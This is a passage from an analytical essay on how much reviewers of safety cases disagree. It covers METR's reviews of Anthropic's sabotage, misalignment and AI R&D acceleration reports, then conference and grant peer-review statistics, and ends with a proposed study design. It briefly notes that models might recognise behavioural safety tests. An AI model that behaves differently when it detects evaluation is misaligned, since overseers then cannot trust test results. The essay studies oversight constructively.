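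The count is biased, however. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them by revising the report. Missing information is the easiest kind of problem to fix, so the remaining issues were likely to be mostly disagreements about reasoning. Published reviews record people's views after weeks of discussion, which can hide how far apart they began, as with the interview analysts in the study by Diemert and colleagues.

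The two reviews were also not independent of each other, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began work. If a criticism appears in both, the two teams may have noticed it separately, or METR may have read it in the draft and agreed.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with access only to the report could have questioned the assumption but could not have learned that it was doubtful.

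METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, but its wording leaves some room for disagreement. METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. Anthropic (2025) gave no precise probability for comparison, saying its authors understood the scenarios too poorly to agree on one. The difference between the two terms mattered in August 2026, when Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

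METR and the DeepMind reviewers also treated unresolved doubts differently. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite three significant outstanding objections, partly because it knew from its own measurements and from earlier models that Opus 4 had limited abilities. Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a safety case has unanswered defeaters, so they would probably have wanted Anthropic to resolve each of METR's objections, or assess the risk from it, before the conclusion was accepted. Two teams that find the same defects could therefore reach opposite verdicts if one is judging whether the model is safe and the other whether the argument proves it.

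### Later reviews and a disputed threshold

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It found most of the evidence clearly presented but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was again about behavioural tests that a model might recognise. Perhaps METR has a stable standard that Anthropic doesn't share, or perhaps Anthropic hadn't fixed the problem. A second outside team could review both reports to help tell which, since one organisation's reviews can't.

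In May, METR was more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Like the DeepMind reviewers' verdict, METR's is about the argument and doesn't imply that the risk was high.

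The sharpest difference concerned Anthropic's next report, from August 2026. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research.

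Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what different readers learned. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

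In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, went further. Based on METR's published findings, she thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

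Most of this disagreement could arise even if reviewers agreed on the facts. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3. The probability that the true figure exceeds the threshold is then about 46%. One honest reviewer could describe the threshold as "not yet" crossed and another as "plausibly crossed". When an estimate is this close to a threshold, readers of a review that reports only which side it falls on can't tell how closely the reviewers agree.

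Later events don't show who was right about July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It would be useful to know what the others thought, and whether they read the evidence differently or wanted more of it.

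### Why these reviews are not experiments

An experiment would give several reviewers the same version of an argument, the same evidence and the same amount of time, and collect their findings before they talked. The published reviews differ in nearly all of these respects:

| Review | What the reviewers had | What the developer could do to the review |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind case, April 2026 | Published documents and a clarification of the top claim | Comment on a draft |
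| Anthropic pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions and an interview with one employee | Check it for confidential information before publication |
| August 2026 report, section on misalignment | The internal report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| August 2026 report, section on automated research | Private report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information |

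The third row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and its feedback led only to minor changes. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight, so a long list of defects from the DeepMind team and a short one from a quick review by METR would be weak evidence of which developer had argued better.

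The reviewers also had different amounts of time and different mandates. METR worked on the pilot report for about ten weeks while Anthropic kept revising it, whereas the DeepMind team responded once to a finished paper. METR assessed the redactions as well as the argument, and the DeepMind team wanted to develop advice on how to conduct reviews. An Anthropic employee reviewing a colleague's report also has different reasons to be lenient or strict than an outsider does who hopes for access next time.

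Redaction also makes the results harder to compare. In its assessment of research acceleration, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A reader who disagrees with METR's conclusion can't tell whether the hidden evidence would change their mind or whether they would interpret it differently, which is the most important thing to establish when two reviewers disagree.

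### Outside assessors since October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since arranged for some outsiders to work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

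In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements should reduce disagreements caused only by one side having seen more evidence, but they may do less to show how much assessors differ from one another. METR works with both companies, which makes it easier to compare their safety arguments by a single standard, but this doesn't test METR's standard against another organisation's. OpenAI's four assessors could provide such a test if two of them reviewed the same argument with the same access and recorded their findings before discussing them. If their agreed scopes don't overlap, each argument will still get only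 one outside opinion.

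## What disagreement implies when a review decides approval

Most approval decisions are made by one reviewer or one panel, so nobody learns what a second would have decided, and the new outside assessors at AI companies may not change that. Simple arithmetic can still show how much a verdict might depend on who reviewed the case. Actual measurements come from conferences and research funders, which have put the same submission through separate reviews. No safety regulator seems to have done this publicly.

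### What a split verdict proves

Suppose every case has a right verdict, either accept or reject. When two reviewers split, exactly one of them is wrong. If they split on a fraction $D$ of cases, each is wrong on at least $D/2$ of them on average. They can also agree and both be wrong, on some further fraction $W$, so

$$\text{average accuracy} = 1 - \frac{D}{2} - W \le 1 - \frac{D}{2}$$

The two invented reviewers in the first section disagreed on 25 of 100 cases, so they could be right at most 87.5% of the time on average. One might be right every time and the other only 75% of the time, but their disagreement doesn't show which is which.

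Counting splits does not measure $W$, so full agreement raises the ceiling to 100%, but the true figure could be anywhere below it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly, because both select papers by how many references they include. If 95 of 100 pumps are safe, two reviewers who accept every pump always agree and are right 95% of the time, but they approve all five dangerous ones.

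The ceiling applies only if there is a right verdict. If one reviewer wants 95% confidence and another wants 99%, they may both apply their own standards correctly and still disagree. Their disagreement then means that their organisation hasn't settled its standard, and that at least one of them will be out of line once it does.

### The same case in front of different reviewers

Let $p$ be the share of competent reviewers who would accept a particular case. Two reviewers chosen at random will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. If 60% of reviewers would accept the case, the probability of disagreement is 48%. If 20% would, it is 32%.

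An author who can resubmit a rejected case to new reviewers has much better odds of approval than these figures suggest. If only 20% of reviewers would accept a case and the author submits it unchanged to five of them in turn, the chance that at least one accepts it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

Panels of three change these odds, but by how much depends on the voting rule:

| Who has to accept | Accepted, if 60% of reviewers would | Accepted, if 20% would | Accepted at least once in five tries, if 20% would |
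|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Two of three | 65% | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 22% | 0.8% | 4% |

A majority vote moves each case towards the verdict most reviewers would give, which helps a lot when opinion is lopsided and very little when it is close. If 60% of reviewers would approve a case, two three-person majority panels would still reach different verdicts 46% of the time. Panels that require unanimity would differ 34% of the time, but mainly because they would reject most such cases.

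Whether unanimity or a majority vote is better depends on why 60% of reviewers accept. If the case is sound and the other 40% are too strict, unanimity wrongly rejects it 78% of the time. If the case instead has a serious defect that each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing, a majority vote makes approval more likely than a single reviewer would, because most reviewers miss the defect. Unanimity cuts the chance of approval from 60% to 22%.

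### What pooling buys

Voting wastes some of what reviewers know, since a reviewer who noticed a defect could show it to the others. If the others recognise a genuine defect when they see it, the panel misses it only when no member notices it. For three independent reviewers who each catch the defect 40% of the time, the chance of missing it is $0.6^3$, or 22%. For five it is 8%. Sharing defects this way gives the protection of a unanimity rule without letting one reviewer's groundless worry block a sound case.

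For scores, the equivalent calculation uses reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the cases. If one reviewer's score has reliability $r$, the average of $J$ reviewers has

$$r_J = \frac{J r}{1 + (J-1)r}$$

*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) applies the Spearman-Brown formula to decisions based on several ratings. If a single reviewer's rating has a reliability of $r = 0.3$, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.56, rising to 0.68 with five reviewers and 0.81 with ten.

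Nobody has measured $r$ for safety cases, but 0.3 is realistic for other kinds of expert review. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal review with a mean of 0.34. For grants, correlations between reviewers often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Low reliability also limits how well any automated system can match the reviewers, according to the same paper. At $r = 0.3$, a program that scored every proposal at its true quality would correlate with a single reviewer's scores at only about $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55.

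Both calculations assume that reviewers miss defects independently. Suppose instead that half of the defects are ones that software engineers never notice, and that each engineer catches 80% of the rest. Each engineer still catches 40% overall, but three together miss just over 50% ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3$), and even a hundred would miss half. If a nurse with the opposite strengths replaces one of the three engineers, the panel misses only 12%.

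Shared mistakes are worse for scores because they increase measured reliability. Suppose that, of the 0.3 in the example, 0.2 comes from the real quality of the cases and 0.1 from an impression that all reviewers share but that is unrelated to safety, such as how polished the document looks. With five reviewers, the formula still gives a reliability of 0.68, but real quality accounts for only 0.45 of the variation in the average score. As more reviewers are added, reliability approaches 1, but the share of variation due to quality never exceeds two thirds.

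### Reviews that somebody ran twice

The best duplicated gates come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence ran its programme and sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers at random and the senior members, called area chairs, by hand to keep the expertise balanced. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the verdicts were:

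| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. This gives a kappa of 0.33. If each paper had a correct verdict, the committees' average accuracy was at most 87%.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021. The committees didn't know that each paper had a second copy. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if papers were accepted at random at the same rate. As before, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. The 882 include 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the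 first reviews, and these count as agreement. Leaving them out raises the disagreement rate to 27%, though both committees would probably have rejected most of them.

These numbers are almost exactly what one would expect if 45% of the papers each had a fifty-fifty chance with either committee and the rest were certain to fail. That would give 100 papers accepted by both committees and 200 splits, and the actual figures were 99 and 203. A smoother range of quality would probably fit as well, but either way the committees were much better at agreeing on what to reject than on what to accept. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern for grants. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the weaker applications 81 to 82% of the time and the top ones only 33 to 35%, and more expert pairs did no better. Part of that gap may arise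 because the best applications scored close to the funding cut-off, which lay near the top of the scale.

For 24 of the 203 split papers in 2021, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts. Anyone who saw only one committee would have thought the decision was clear.

Afterwards Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, and received comments on 99 of the split papers. In 48% of the responses, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". It rejected four papers for that reason,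 and the committees disagreed about whether the flaws in two more were fatal.

The 2021 data also show that when one verdict is rare, two committees can agree on most papers largely by chance. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for longer talks or special mention, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with just three in common. The committees would have disagreed on only 5.8% of papers, but that is barely better than chance. A safety gate that passes nearly everything has the same problem, because its rejections are rare.

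#### Grant panels

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers rated and critiqued 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in a replica of the agency's review process. Their scores and written critiques showed no agreement on the applications' quality. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

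That result probably understates how much reviewers agree. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that all 25 applications had won funding, some only after revision. When applications are all fairly good, they differ little in quality, so reliability falls even if reviewers are just as careful. The estimate of zero also came from 83 ratings and had a confidence interval reaching 0.14. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. A study that used only safety cases polished enough to reach a regulator could likewise find low agreement because the cases differ little in quality.

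Even 0.61 allows many errors when the decision is competitive. NIH funded about 18% of these applications, and Bartoš and Martinková estimate that around 40% of those selected would not belong to the true top 18%. They treat this as a minimum because it assumes that reviewers are trying to measure the right thing.

Discussion doesn't necessarily help. In an earlier study, *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had four panels, with 42 reviewers between them, score applications from one pool. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report the results as Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. The fall below zero could be chance with so few panels, but discussion clearly made each panel more united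 without bringing the panels closer to one another. Members had talked about what the scores meant, and each panel seems to have settled on its own interpretation. A safety panel that reports consensus may also have settled on an interpretation of its own.

Some review is more consistent than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* reports high agreement among the experts who judged a large European research programme, even before they met. But such inconsistency isn't unusual. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports a kappa of 0.11 for rejecting a manuscript, across 2,264 manuscripts.

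### How approving a safety case is different

Safety reviewers should agree more than reviewers of papers or grants do. Conferences have limited space and funders have limited money, so their reviewers have to rank good work against other good work, partly by taste, whereas a safety regulator can approve every case or none. Whether a pump will deliver an overdose is also a more factual question than whether a paper is exciting. But a safety case can be hundreds of pages long, and a dangerous omission may be much harder to spot than a dull idea, which could make safety reviewers agree less.

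Errors also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Rejecting a good paper delays it by a few months, since the author can send it elsewhere. Approving a dangerous pump can kill people, while rejecting a safe one costs money and may keep patients on a worse machine. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection, a reviewer should approve only when more than 99% confident that the system is safe. If it is nine times as bad, 90% is enough. Two reviewers who are both 95% confident will disagree about approval if one uses the first ratio and the other uses the second, and more evidence about the pump's software won't necessarily change that.

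When wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections, a safety review can justify an approval rule that would be unreasonable at a conference. Suppose five of 100 cases are dangerous, and each reviewer rejects a dangerous case 40% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. On average, a majority rule with three reviewers approves 92 sound cases and 3.2 dangerous ones, while a unanimity rule approves 69 and 1.1. Unanimity therefore holds back 23 more sound cases to stop about two more dangerous ones, which is justified if a wrong approval is more than 11 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

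An author can also usually revise a safety case between reviews, so resubmission can improve the case. If a case has ten serious defects, each new reviewer catches 40% of those that remain, and the author fixes every defect found, about two are left after three rounds and fewer than one after five. If the author changes nothing of substance, each new review only raises the chance that some reviewer will approve the same flawed case. A regulator can tell the two situations apart by giving each new reviewer all earlier objections, so that the reviewer can check whether the author addressed them.

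When reviewers disagree, regulators can also accept a weaker claim or approve a narrower use. At Sizewell B, the experts never agreed on the stronger reliability figure, and the regulators accepted a weaker one because the plant had a second line of protection. A hospital regulator could approve the pump for only a few closely watched wards.

### What each of the three views would change

Bloomfield and Rushby propose making the argument clearer. In an approval review, a reviewer who rejects a case would then have to name the premise they doubt, and the author could supply evidence about it. This seems worthwhile even if reviewers don't agree more often, because the decision maker would know what they disagreed about.

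Data from other fields suggest caution about how much a clearer threshold would increase agreement. Cortes and Lawrence found that about 46% of the variation in NeurIPS scores came from quality that reviewers agreed on, 9% from some reviewers being stricter than others, and 46% from individual opinions about particular papers. Perfectly aligning everyone's strictness would have raised the reliability of one review only from 0.46 to 0.50. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. They think clearer criteria and more structured forms are the most promising remedy, but expect only incremental gains. If safety reviewers are similar, agreeing on a general threshold won't be enough, and the clarification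 would have to address the particular case, as Assurance 2.0 tries to do.

People who doubt, as Strigini does, that experts can write everything down would pool reviewers instead. Pooling can improve reliability, but Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.75 would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application at the reliability levels reported in earlier grant studies. Few regulators could afford that many for a 500-page case. It would be cheaper to have three people from different professions write down their findings separately, swap them, and only then meet. Whoever makes the decision should also receive the separate notes.

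Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence leads to putting less weight on the verdict. A single acceptance may be worth little. With the same invented reviewers, 5% of cases are dangerous before any review, compared with 3.4% of the cases one reviewer accepts. The figure falls to 1.5% for cases that three independent reviewers all accept, but stays at 3.4% if the three share every blind spot. A rejection is more informative, since 17% of the cases one reviewer rejects are dangerous. A decision maker should therefore pay close attention to a lone objector's reasons and give less weight to a lone approval.

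Relying less on the verdict also means relying more on measures taken after approval, such as monitoring, limits on early use and a plan for withdrawal. Diemert and colleagues note that the evidence behind a case can change over time and undermine claims previously thought true, so even a correct approval can go out of date.

These three answers are compatible, but their costs differ. Naming the disputed premise costs almost nothing, so regulators could start there. Extra reviewers make most sense where a wrong approval would be catastrophic and irreversible. If a hospital can switch a system off at the first warning sign, the money might be better spent on monitoring.

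### Whether review is worth it anyway

Review can make a system safer even if a second reviewer would have given a different verdict, because reviewers find problems and authors fix them. The operator in the ASPEN project got backups that the developer had not planned, and METR's questions led Anthropic to discover that one of its assumptions was doubtful. Graydon and Holloway observe that engineers who later modify a system can use its safety case to understand why the design was safe, so the benefit may also outlast the decision.

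But there is less evidence for the improvement than one might expect. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a Cochrane review that found "little empirical evidence on the effects of grant-giving peer review". An author can also satisfy an objection by rewriting a sentence without changing the device. And some objections are wrong. When GPT-4 generated doubts about two industrial safety cases, the developers confirmed only a quarter of the doubts as reasonable or as real errors, and each of the others would have taken up someone's time.

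The reply also defends review in general better than it defends gates. If review is valuable because it leads to repairs, colleagues could provide it without any power to block the system. The best reason for a gate is that authors take objections more seriously when someone can reject the case. That seems plausible, but then the benefit comes from the threat of rejection, which works best when rejection depends on the state of the case. If authors learn that the outcome is mostly luck, they have less reason to fix anything and more reason to resubmit.

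Somebody also has to decide when the repairs are finished. However much a review has improved the case, whoever approves it accepts any defects that remain, so the accuracy of the final verdict matters as much as before. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep reviewing and to count the real defects that reviews remove, but not to treat the final acceptance as strong evidence of safety.

### The missing experiment

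A study of a kind common in grant research could remove much of this uncertainty. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used reviews of 48 proposals by 412 scientists. Each scientist read three proposals and each proposal had about 26 readers, which let the researchers separate differences between proposals from differences between reviewers. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with twelve. All the proposals had eventually won funding, so these figures may be low for the reason Erosheva and colleagues give.

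A version for safety arguments could use 24 reviewers and 12 short cases about medical devices:

- Half of the reviewers would be safety engineers and half would be clinicians, to test the effect of background.
- Researchers would plant five known defects in each of eight cases, including at least one that should block approval. The other four would be as sound as a separate team could make them, to measure wrongful rejections.
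- Every case would come in three versions: a GSN diagram, the same argument in prose, and the diagram with a written justification for each step.
- Each reviewer would read six cases, two in each version, and record defects, confidence and a verdict before talking to anyone. Each case would then have 12 readers, with two engineers and two clinicians for each version.
- Three months later, each reviewer would read two of their cases again, to measure how consistent they are with themselves.
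- After the first readings, reviewers would see one another's objections and mark each as valid or not, and serious or not. Separate panels would then discuss the same case, to see whether they converge on the same verdict or only agree internally.

If each reading took a day, the 192 readings would need about two and a half times the effort that six people spent reviewing the single DeepMind case.

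Bloomfield and Rushby's view would gain support if reviewers disagreed less often about the version with justifications. Strigini's would gain support if many disagreements about that version remained even after reviewers had seen each other's notes. Graydon and Holloway's suspicion would look well founded if reviewers mostly agreed but approved the cases with blocking defects.

A study of this size would detect only large effects. Each version would have 72 pairs of readers who saw the same case in the same form, and because the pairs overlap, a fall in split verdicts from 40% to 25% might well go undetected. Effects on how often readers find defects should be easier to detect, since there would be 480 chances to find a planted one. Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, however. To check this, some of the cases could come from real systems whose faults were discovered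 years later, with the names removed and the original mistakes left in.
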